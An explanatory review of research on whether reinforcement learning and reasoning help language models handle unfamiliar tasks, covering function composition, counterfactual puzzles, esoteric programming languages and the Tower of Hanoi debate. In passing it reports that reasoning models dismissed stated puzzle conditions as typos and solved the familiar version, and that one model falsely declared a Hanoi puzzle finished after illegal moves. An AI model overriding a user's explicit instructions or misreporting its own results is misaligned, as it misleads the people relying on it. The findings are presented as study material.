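The strongest reply comes from an experiment in which the skills are known in advance. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 string-transforming functions with meaningless names. func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters and func_15 puts « » around each letter, so applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives «a»«b».

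Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned the single functions. It solved problems with the definitions in view and was then fine-tuned on its correct solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to remember what each function name meant. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on nested pairs of functions, with a reward only for the right final string. The test problems used functions that had not appeared in the reinforcement learning stage.

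Reinforcement learning on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on nested pairs and near zero on deeper nesting. Training on pairs brought accuracy on pairs to 64%. It also raised accuracy on three nested functions from 5% to around 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two. These gains depended on the reward as well as the data. When Yuan and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on correct solutions to the same pairs, it solved only 15% of new pairs and never more than 2.6% of the three-function problems.

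On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's lead in pass@k shrank with more samples, as Yue and colleagues had found. On problems with five functions, it grew from 4 points with one sample to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies had trained and tested on tasks the base models could already do, so the models had little need to learn anything else.

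Training on pairs also changed the errors. Before it, more than half of the failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the nesting altogether. Afterwards this error disappeared, and most remaining mistakes were in applying a single function.

Some of the improvement carried over to Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on nested string functions, but not on Countdown, it solved 35%. It solved only about 6% of four-number puzzles, and a model that had not learned the Countdown basics failed completely.

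This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than make a base model's usual answers more frequent, but weaker evidence that the model learned the idea of composition from scratch. Llama's training data included a lot of computer code, which is full of nested functions, and the model already solved 5% of the three-function problems when the training on pairs began. From that training, it learned to apply composition reliably to functions identified only by name.

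A later experiment shows how much the results of reinforcement learning depend on the model's earlier training. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains. Otherwise it produced no improvement, even though the model could do each part. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. One possible explanation is that Yuan and colleagues rewarded pairs, which their model could already sometimes get right, while a model that starts with three to five parts may succeed too rarely to earn any reward. The arrow-following models failed for a similar reason when their training contained no easy problems.

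*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but that training on the individual skills might not be enough for a model to do combined tasks.

Even when a model learns to combine skills, it doesn't learn all combinations equally well. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown and represented each solution as a tree of operations. The models solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training and produced solutions with new tree shapes. But they learned balanced trees such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deep ones, and they stayed unreliable on trees that keep branching to the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

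### A harder instance, a combination or a new method

Running functions one after another is the simplest way to combine them. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested more demanding kinds of combination, using math problems generated from 40 templates. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time, then tested it on matched problems that differed in a controlled way.

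In the mildest case, the test problem was a harder version of the training problem. For example, a model might practise counting the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon and then be tested on a 12-sided figure. When the model trained on the two lowest levels of difficulty and was tested on the third, the results varied a lot by subject. On logic puzzles it started at 30% and gained 61 points at the practised difficulty and 53 at the harder one. In geometry it gained 31 points at the practised difficulty and 8 at the harder one. For greatest common divisors, accuracy at the third level rose only from 6% to 10%, and accuracy at the fifth level stayed at 3% even after training on the first four. ProRL had reported that models gain most where they start out weak, but Sun and colleagues found no consistent relation between the two.

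Other tests needed two skills that the model had practised separately. One pair consisted of finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials. The combined problem asked for the greatest common divisor of

$$x^5+x^3-x^2-1 \quad\text{and}\quad x^4-3x^2-4$$

The first polynomial factors as $(x^2+1)(x^3-1)$ and the second as $(x^2+1)(x^2-4)$, so the answer is $x^2+1$. Training did not improve performance on this combination. In most of the other pairings, training greatly improved performance on the individual skills, by nearly 70 points in one case, but improved performance on the combination by about 6 points at best. Two pairings showed larger gains on the combination, of 7.5 and 15 points, but these gains shrank when Sun and colleagues replaced either skill with a similar one.

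Yuan and colleagues argue that this failure was expected because the training never rewarded combining skills. Their own model, trained only on single functions, failed in the same way. Their argument is fair but may not fully explain the failure. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose problems that can't be solved by using one skill and then the other. To find the common divisor of two polynomials, a model has to see that factors of polynomials play the same role as factors of numbers, and neither kind of training problem teaches this.

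The most difficult tests look like the training problems but require a different method. In training, the model goes through cases one at a time to count the five-letter words it can make from three c's, two a's and two t's. In the test, the model must count the words of length $n$ it can make from three letters, each available $n-1$ times. Going through the cases is now impractical, but there is a short solution. With unlimited copies of each letter there would be $3^n$ words, and the only ones to remove are the three that repeat a single letter $n$ times, so the answer is $3^n-3$.

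Accuracy on such problems was near zero in most settings, before and after training. It rose noticeably in only one setting, by 10 points, and there the model was still using the old method, which worked on the simpler versions. For matrix rank, the number of independent rows in a matrix, training raised accuracy on the ordinary problems by 56 points but lowered it on the unconventional ones from 70% to 40%. The model had apparently been able to solve the unconventional problems and then lost much of that ability because the training rewarded another approach.

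The design is harsh, since nothing in training encourages the model to look for a second method. Still, a person or a model faces the same situation when a problem only looks familiar. The results come from small models and 1,000 training problems at a time, so they are limited evidence of what reinforcement learning can do at a larger scale.

Sun and colleagues also saw larger reasoning models choose poor strategies. When DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, got matrix problems wrong, it spent about 65% of its chain of thought on calculation at the lowest difficulty and less than 40% at the seventh level. As difficulty rose, it spent more of its chain of thought guessing at the answer, even though its individual calculations became more accurate.

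### Sharpening and discovery

Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, suggest reconciling these findings by distinguishing two effects of training. Sharpening raises the probability of correct answers the base model already produces, while discovery leads to solutions it almost never produced.

In their view, reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing strategies when the model may write only a short answer (they mention fewer than 8,192 tokens), the training problems are narrow, and only a correct final answer earns reward. Once one path succeeds, training makes the model take it more often, which earns more reward for that path, and the model stops taking other paths. As evidence, they cite experiments in which rewarding proper formatting, or agreement with the model's own most common answer, improved scores on standard mathematics benchmarks, even though such rewards can't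 teach a model any mathematics.

The training run in the table above fits this description well. It used 2,000 competition problems, a limit of 8,192 tokens and a right-or-wrong reward. In earlier work, Setlur and Kumar found that rewarding progress at intermediate steps let models solve many problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 samples.

Discovery, they argue, comes from chaining skills that the model already has. The most important example is the cycle of trying, checking and trying again. A simple calculation shows when this cycle helps. Suppose that each attempt is correct with probability $p$, that the model accepts a correct attempt with probability $b$, and that it accepts a wrong one with probability $a$. If it makes fresh attempts until it accepts one, the final answer is correct with probability

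$$\frac{p\,b}{p\,b+(1-p)\,a}$$

With $p = 0.2$, $b = 0.9$ and $a = 0.1$, accuracy rises from 20% for a single attempt to 69%. If the model can't tell right answers from wrong ones, so that $a = b$, the formula gives $p$ and extra attempts don't improve accuracy. The benefit comes from the model being better at checking answers than at finding them, which Setlur and Kumar call a verification-generation gap.

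A base model may be able to do each part of this cycle but rarely string many rounds together. If it has a one-in-ten chance of checking and revising at each step, it will complete five rounds in a row about once in 100,000 samples. Reinforcement learning can lengthen these chains gradually. Chains with one extra round succeed slightly more often, so training makes them more common, which gives the model more chances to add another round. Setlur and Kumar think this explains why the outputs of models like DeepSeek-R1 grew longer during training. They also report that a model that has learned to chain rounds together can continue to improve with a larger token budget than it had in training.

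This is the most plausible account of how training on mathematics could help with an unfamiliar task, since trying, checking and trying again isn't specific to mathematics. But the cycle's success depends on the numbers in the formula, and all of them may be worse on an unfamiliar task. If $p$ falls from 20% to 1%, the same quality of checking gives a correct answer only about 8% of the time. Checking may also get worse, because a model that doesn't know a task's rules can't easily tell whether it has followed them.

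### Transfer to other subjects

If reinforcement learning teaches a general procedure, its benefits should appear outside the subjects used in training, as Lambert predicted. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing 18 open models with public training data to the models they came from, on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, medicine, law, finance and fact-checking.

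On average, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 2.87 points within the subjects used in training and lowered it by 3.19 points outside them. Results varied widely between models. One programming model gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 in other subjects, while a larger model of the same family gained about 25 in both. Twelve of the 18 models got worse outside their training subjects, but eight got worse inside them too, which suggests that some of these models were poorly trained.

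The benefits carried over between mathematics and programming. Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.18 points in mathematics and 4.77 in programming. Those trained only on programming gained 9.49 points in programming and 15.44 in mathematics. In medicine, law and the other subjects that depend on knowledge, models trained on mathematics, programming or both lost an average of 0.27 points.

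These models differed in many ways besides their subjects, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of the same small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, each on 40,000 problems from mathematics, programming or knowledge-based subjects. None made a statistically significant overall gain in the subjects it hadn't trained on. The mathematics model gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 in the other subjects. Training on knowledge-based questions improved the model's mathematics but made it slightly worse at knowledge-based questions.

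When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, though, accuracy outside mathematics rose by 1.41 points, a small but statistically significant gain. They emphasise that this was still about 5 points less than the gain in mathematics. The rise may still matter, because the first model's accuracy outside mathematics fell. That model had already learned to write long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, so it may have had fewer general skills left to learn.

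The study is strong evidence against the idea that training on mathematics improves reasoning everywhere, but it is less informative about unfamiliar tasks. Medical and legal questions are absent from the later training but common in the text used to train base models, and a small model may fail on them because it lacks medical or legal knowledge. Better reasoning can't supply a missing fact about a drug. It could help much more in a task where the model can find the missing facts by trying things out, but none of the 16 benchmarks tests that.

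### How far an existing repertoire can reach

If a model's existing skills are small pieces that can be combined, selecting among them can explain success on many new problems. The 25 string functions can form almost ten million different chains of five. A model that knows the functions and has one reliable way of nesting them could solve nearly all of these chains without any new skill, whereas a model that had stored only complete solutions could solve only those it had seen. On this reading, Yue and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest, since both think reinforcement learning works with abilities the base model already has.

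A model can also adapt during an attempt by selecting among strategies it already has. If it tries coordinates on a geometry problem, gets stuck and switches to a symmetry argument, it has used the failure to choose a better method, even if it learned both methods in training. A high pass@k doesn't show that a model can do this, because an outside checker picks the correct answer from the samples. When a base model solves a problem in one sample out of 50, it has produced the right strategy, but the result doesn't show that the model can tell which strategy is right.

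Selection doesn't explain success when the model lacks something the task requires. The letter models could not have learned what an undefined label meant by choosing among strategies they already had. Selection also doesn't guarantee the right choice when a task resembles a familiar one. In the matrix problems, training on the usual method made the model worse at cases that needed a different method.

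In a game without instructions, a model can't rely on existing knowledge for facts such as which key moves the blue block, but it can find them during the attempt using a procedure it already knows, for instance by pressing each key once and writing down what changes. Comparing pass@k before and after training can't show whether a model does this, because the samples are independent.

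## Familiar tasks with one rule changed

A model trained on millions of sums may have learned how to add, or it may have learned the usual answers to sums in base 10. To tell these apart, experimenters keep the logic of a task and change one of its conventions. If accuracy falls, the model may have been relying on something specific to the familiar version.

To add 27 and 35 in base 10, you add 7 and 5 to get twelve, write 2, carry 1 and get 62. In base 9, you carry at nine instead of ten. Twelve is nine plus three, so you write 3, carry 1 and get 63. The procedure is otherwise the same, so a model that has learned it in general should be able to do both.

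### Counterfactual tasks

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, called such altered versions counterfactual tasks and built a suite of 11. They write a task as a function $f_w(x)$, where $x$ is the problem and $w$ is the set of conventions that apply. If $w$ changes from base 10 to base 9, the sum 27 + 35 has a different answer, though $f$ is still addition. In other tasks, the model had to work with a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, judge whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places, or give the finger positions for chords on a retuned guitar.

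A model could fail these tasks simply because it ignored the new convention, so Wu and colleagues also asked a much easier question under the same instructions. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. The number after 18 is 20, so a model that answers 19 has ignored the instruction.

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, all models from 2023 or earlier. On most of the altered tasks, the models did better than chance but substantially worse than on the ordinary versions. GPT-4 still did worse on the altered tasks when asked to reason step by step. The researchers concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual conventions.

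### Rare versions can also be harder

That conclusion depends on the two versions being about equally hard. Wu and colleagues chose their number bases with this in mind, but two tasks can be equally hard in principle while one is harder in practice. Most people would make more mistakes adding in base 9 than in base 10, even though they understand how to add.

Suppose a solver adds base-9 numbers by converting them to base 10 and back. To add 27 and 35, it converts them to 25 and 32, adds those to get 57, and converts 57 back to 63. That takes four operations, while the same problem in base 10 takes only the addition. If each operation is correct 95% of the time, independently of the others, the solver scores 95% in base 10 and $0.95^4$, or about 81%, in base 9. Its accuracy drops by about 14 points even though it understands both bases.

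Wrong answers can help show why a model failed. A model that answers 62 to the base 9 problem has fallen back on base 10, while one that answers 64 has probably made a slip. Giving the solver more time also helps distinguish these causes. Someone who understands base 9 but lacks practice can work slowly and check the result, so the gap between the familiar and altered tasks should shrink. More time may not help a model that mistakes the altered task for the familiar one.

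### OpenAI's o1 on common and rare versions

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on five tasks that each had a common and a rare version. One common task was to form an acronym from the first letter of each word, and the rare version used the second letter. Another was to sort a list alphabetically, and the rare version reversed the order. Five older models did much better on the common versions of at least some tasks, while o1 scored about the same on both versions. For acronyms, o1 got 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one.

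o1 still used far more reasoning tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, and for an unusual cipher than for a common one. On the other three tasks, it used about the same number for the rare and common versions.

Scores this close to 100% leave little room to show a gap, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in the list began with the letter i, o1 was substantially better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. o1 also decoded messages in ROT13, the 13-place shift from the letter-string experiments, and in a 12-place shift, which is much rarer in online text. It did equally well on both shifts when the message was a likely piece of English, but better on ROT13 when the message was less likely.

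Counting 12 places along the alphabet is no harder than counting 13, so the gap is difficult to explain by anything except how often each cipher appeared in the model's training data. Accuracy on the cipher task also depended on the probability of the message. o1 scored 92% on the most likely messages and 47% on the least likely, even though the letter-by-letter procedure is the same for any message. This means o1 wasn't carrying out the procedure exactly. It could still have learned the procedure, since a person decoding by hand would probably also catch more slips in an ordinary sentence than in an odd one.

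Reasoning seems to have removed most of the gap on the easier tasks and less of it on the harder ones. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because o1 differs from the older models in many other ways.

### Puzzles that look familiar

Models that let users turn reasoning on or off allow a cleaner comparison. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested several of them in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* and found that reasoning often made results worse on the problems they used.

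Researchers altered well-known puzzles and competition problems so that the usual solution no longer applied. In one classic puzzle, every pair of rabbits keeps breeding, and the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence. Another prompt included a statement that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

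On 80 altered puzzles, Qwen3-32B got 67.7% right with reasoning off and 37.2% with it on. Turning reasoning on also lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, from 73.3% to 52.8%, but made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored about 66% either way. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B, scored 38.4%, higher than the 30.2% for the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-32B.

The alterations made the puzzles much easier, so difficulty can't explain these failures. The new condition also appeared in the models' reasoning. Jang and colleagues had another language model check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each chain of thought reflected the condition. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, they did in 96% of cases, but the model answered only 38% of those correctly. In the rest, it mentioned the condition and then explained it away, so it failed because it did not treat the puzzle as new,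 rather than because it was unable to solve it.

Jang and colleagues also limited how long Qwen3-32B could reason about AIME competition problems. When the model reached the limit, they inserted a sentence to tell it that time was short and it had to answer immediately.

| Limit on reasoning | Original problems | Altered problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 tokens | 28.7% | 51.5% |
| 6,000 tokens | 50.0% | 39.7% |
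| 10,000 tokens | 57.4% | 36.0% |
| No added limit | 72.8% | 29.6% |

With more reasoning, the model did much better on the original problems and steadily worse on the altered ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if lack of practice were the problem. Accuracy on altered MATH500 problems also fell, from 42.0% under the tightest limit on reasoning to 30.6% with no added limit.

The chains of thought themselves show how this happens. Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph with the solution to the original problem and the solution to the altered one, using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. If $s_i^{\text{orig}}$ and $s_i^{\text{alt}}$ are the two similarities for paragraph $i$ out of $n$, the share of the reasoning that follows the familiar solution is

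$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[s_i^{\text{orig}} > s_i^{\text{alt}}\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the paragraph is closer to the original solution and 0 otherwise. Accuracy held up until this share reached about 40% and then dropped sharply. In chains that ended in a wrong answer, the share grew as the reasoning went on. Once the model starts on the familiar solution, its own earlier text becomes part of the input and makes the next familiar step more likely.

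People who type "permanently infertile" into a famous rabbit puzzle may well have made a mistake, and guessing what a user meant is often useful. Jang and colleagues accept that a model is not wrong merely to suspect an error. They tried adding prompts that ruled out typos and told the model to follow the instructions as written. The most effective prompt raised accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 42.7% without lowering accuracy on the originals, but this was still far below the 75.7% the model scored on the originals with the same prompt.

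The test is also small, with 34 altered AIME problems and 80 puzzle variants built from only ten basic puzzles. Its models date from early 2025 or before, so current models may behave differently. But the results explain why reasoning could help o1 and hurt Qwen3. "Use the second letter of each word" is hard to misread, whereas an odd condition in a famous problem looks like a mistake. Extra reasoning gives a model more opportunity to carry out the letter instruction, but also more opportunity to dismiss the odd condition as an error.

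### Unfamiliar programming languages

A programming language can change nearly every convention at once while the problem stays the same. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, gave five models 80 short programming problems in each of five esoteric languages, which are deliberately strange and have almost no practical use. Brainfuck, for example, has eight single-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change their values by one at a time. This program prints the letter A:

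`++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.`

The program adds 8 to a cell eight times, adds 1 to reach 65, the standard code for A, and prints the letter. Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a two-dimensional grid, and Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda programs are built entirely from functions applied to other functions, and Shakespeare programs read like the script of a play.

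The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript but almost none in the esoteric languages, even with the full documentation in the prompt. Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested coding agents on the same problems in four of the esoteric languages. A coding agent is a model in a harness that lets it edit files and run programs. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. It also gives the number of projects labelled with each language in May 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, compared with 684,596 for Python.

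| Language | GitHub projects | Documentation only | Up to five rounds with error messages | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0% | 1.2% | Not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

Without an interpreter to run its code, GPT-5.4 had to write a correct program from the manual without testing it. Adding three solved examples to the prompt made no statistically significant difference across the models. In the test with up to five rounds, the model could revise its answer after seeing its program's output, the expected output and any error messages. This helped a little in Brainfuck and Befunge-98. In these tests, the models solved only problems from the easiest quarter of the set.

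Examples in the prompt can help more when a programming language resembles a familiar one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, a 2025 paper, tested models on several languages, including Pyth, a relative of Python. According to Sharma and Chopra, examples raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8% because the models could reuse what they knew about Python.

Sharma and Chopra think the low scores are mainly due to a lack of training data, but their own counts don't fit this very well. Whitespace has more projects than Befunge-98, yet every model scored zero in Whitespace, and the highest score in any language was in Befunge-98. The languages are also difficult by design, and a skilled programmer with only a Brainfuck manual and a pencil would probably fail most of these problems too.

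Sharma and Chopra reply that models can solve problems from mathematical olympiads, so difficulty alone can't produce scores this low. But olympiad problems use familiar notation, so solving them doesn't show how hard it is to write Brainfuck. They acknowledge that settling the matter would take an experiment with an artificial language, varying training exposure while keeping the complexity of the syntax constant.

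The coding agents' results rule out the strongest version of the claim. The same model went from 0% to 100% in Whitespace, so having few Whitespace programs in its training data can't have set a hard limit on what it could do.

### What running the code makes possible

Error messages alone don't explain the improvement, since GPT-5.4 already received them in the earlier experiment. The agents could run programs as often as they liked and keep their files throughout a session of 80 problems. They could submit each program to six hidden tests up to three times, and learned only how many tests it had passed.

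The strongest agents also avoided writing much of the unfamiliar code by hand. Although the instructions hadn't suggested it, they wrote Python programs that generated programs in Brainfuck or Befunge-98, a technique that Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming. On one Brainfuck problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first submitted a handwritten program of 1,884 characters, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced a program of 24,500 characters, which passed every test. In Python, the agent could name each memory cell and reuse a working piece of arithmetic instead of keeping track of everything in a long string of symbols.

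When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. In the earlier experiment, GPT-5.4 solved 6% of the Brainfuck problems with five rounds of feedback. It solved 36% when it could test handwritten programs freely, and 99% when it could also use generators. The set-ups differ in other respects, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much each kind of help contributed.

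The agents wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck, and they needed a working understanding of Brainfuck's rules for the output to be correct. It is partly true that they never really learned to program in Brainfuck, because they turned the task into Python, using a technique that was surely in their training data. But Opus 4.6 changed its approach after a failure without being told what had gone wrong. This is adaptation during the attempt, even if the new strategy came from what the model already knew.

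Weaker agents needed more than a description of the strategy. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 written advice to build generators and test them, but it solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems both with and without the advice. It solved 64 with a small library of Python helper code that contained no solutions. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the advice and to 53 with the library. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with the library.

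Sharma and colleagues varied the number of test runs allowed per problem from three to unlimited. Opus 4.6 improved as the limit rose, but Haiku 4.5 stayed near zero in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98. Opus 4.6 also needed about half as many tokens as Sonnet 4.6 to solve the first 20 Befunge-98 problems, because a generator that works on one problem reduces the tokens needed for later ones.

The six agents scored between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs in Python, but their averages in the esoteric languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. Tests in familiar languages would not have revealed these differences.

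### Languages with real users

Esoteric languages are extreme cases. In a more practical language, some tasks can be much more familiar to a model than others. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on FORM, a specialised language for symbolic mathematics. Without documentation, no model wrote a syntactically valid program for any of 100 problems. On 32 other problems, however, GLM-5.3, a large open model, completed 46.9%, also without documentation. The paper attributes the difference to the problems themselves, since the 32 were self-contained and closer to general symbolic programming, while the 100 relied on features peculiar to FORM.

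*Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) let models learn Cangjie, a recent programming language from Huawei, during the task by exploring its documentation and trying out their code. The paper reports that this worked significantly better than fine-tuning the models on Cangjie or retrieving relevant passages for them. It covers only one language, and the method depends on good documentation and informative error messages.

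Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) tested 16 models on TIS-100, a puzzle game in which the player programs a grid of tiny processors, each with two storage slots and room for 15 lines of code. The models were given the game, its manual, and between 10 and 45 minutes for each of 55 puzzles. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra solved all 55.

Players have shared their best solutions on a public leaderboard for about a decade. Wincon withheld the leaderboard during the test, but the models may well have trained on it, so solving the puzzles is weak evidence of adaptation. The models' attempts to improve on the players' solutions are more informative. The game scores a program on its running time, the number of processors it uses and its number of instructions. Wincon counted a model's program as new only if no player's program equalled or beat it on all three. The models found 133 such programs across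 18 puzzles, and three of them ran faster than any player's program for the same puzzle.

A model can't have copied a program that wasn't on the leaderboard, though it may have improved a player's solution. Within days, players had improved on most of the models' programs.

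## Puzzles made longer: Tower of Hanoi and the dispute over it

A task can also become unfamiliar by getting longer, even if its rules stay the same. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple gave reasoning models increasingly long versions of four well-known puzzles. They found that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, and concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities. Critics replied in the same month that the experiments were flawed.

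Most of the dispute concerns Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of $n$ discs with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disc at a time, never puts a larger disc on a smaller one, and has to get the whole stack to the third peg. To move ten discs, you move the top nine to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and then move the nine back on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the smallest number of moves for $n$ discs, then

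$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \quad M(1) = 1, \quad \text{so} \quad M(n) = 2^n - 1$$

This gives 7 moves for three discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. Each move is easy to choose. On odd-numbered moves, the smallest disc goes to the next peg in a fixed direction, which depends only on whether $n$ is odd or even. On even-numbered moves, the solver makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc where it is.

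### Four puzzles and three ranges of difficulty

The second puzzle, Checker Jumping, has $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row with one gap between the colours. The colours have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one opposing checker, which takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

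Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared reasoning models with non-reasoning versions of the same models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model produced 25 answers per puzzle size without tools, and could write up to 64,000 tokens in most tests. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

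On the shortest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, with fewer tokens. On medium-length puzzles, the reasoning models did better, even when the ordinary models could use the same number of tokens on repeated attempts. On the longest puzzles, both kinds of model scored zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs.

Two further results surprised the researchers. The models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, but then used fewer as they approached the size at which they failed, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. The fall was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models also failed at about the same sizes when the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle.

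### Small errors in long lists

Grading a whole list of moves as right or wrong turns a small error rate per move into a large error rate per puzzle. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it solves the $n$-disk puzzle with probability $p^{\,2^n-1}$.

| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move | 99.99% accuracy per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
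| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Practically 0% | Practically 0% | 4% |

A model that makes one error per thousand moves would fail nearly two-thirds of ten-disc puzzles, though that error rate would be excellent on most benchmarks. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so accuracy can drop from high to almost zero as a few discs are added, even though the model works the same way.

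However, a constant error rate per move doesn't fit the Apple results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all the five-disc puzzles. If "nearly all" means 95%, it should have solved about 66% of the eight-disc puzzles at the same error rate, but it solved almost none. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The model apparently made more mistakes per move when there were more discs, even early in the solution.

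Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, a setting that always picks the most probable token. It failed completely at eight discs, where it had scored 18.2% with ordinary random sampling. Unlucky sampling therefore doesn't explain the collapse, but accumulated errors still could, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports that explanation. Models had to write the first part of a ten-disc solution, with the disc labels shuffled so that a memorized answer would not work. Accuracy collapsed as the required number of moves grew, and the curve matched the paper's formula for how small random errors accumulate.

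*BeyondBench* (2025) includes an example of what can happen after the first error. The ordinary version of Qwen3-4B wrote 22 correct moves of a seven-disc puzzle and then put disc 5 on top of disc 3. It continued with illegal moves for another 40 lines, and on line 63 it wrote that all the discs had reached the last peg. A seven-disc puzzle takes at least 127 moves, and 63 is the minimum for six discs.

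### Whether the models ran out of room

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment drafted largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, argued that the models had failed because the answers were too long for the 64,000-token limit. At about ten tokens per move, twelve discs need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000. The objection is valid for tests with thirteen or more discs, which Shojaee and colleagues removed from the revised paper.

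The token limit can't directly explain failures at eight discs, where the list needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models stopped before reaching the limit. In someone else's replication, one model wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But stopping early would leave the list incomplete, whereas the Apple researchers found illegal moves, typically around move 40 or 50 of 255. A tendency toward short answers could more plausibly explain the fall in reasoning tokens, though other evidence also suggests that reasoning models abandon promising approaches too soon.

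Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each request started from the position reached by the previous moves. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more discs. When two copies took turns, they had trouble with four or more discs and often moved discs back and forth indefinitely without breaking any rules.

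This is good evidence that the collapse at eight discs doesn't come from the length of a single answer, at least for this model. It doesn't rule out accumulated errors, because the model still had to answer every request correctly. Ten trials per size are also too few to locate the point of collapse precisely.

### Crossings with no solution

Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. With a boat for three people, no solution exists for six or more pairs, but the original experiment counted failures on these puzzles against the models. Shojaee and colleagues restricted the revised analysis to fewer than six pairs. They replied that most of their models already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and that the first illegal move could come as early as the fourth move.

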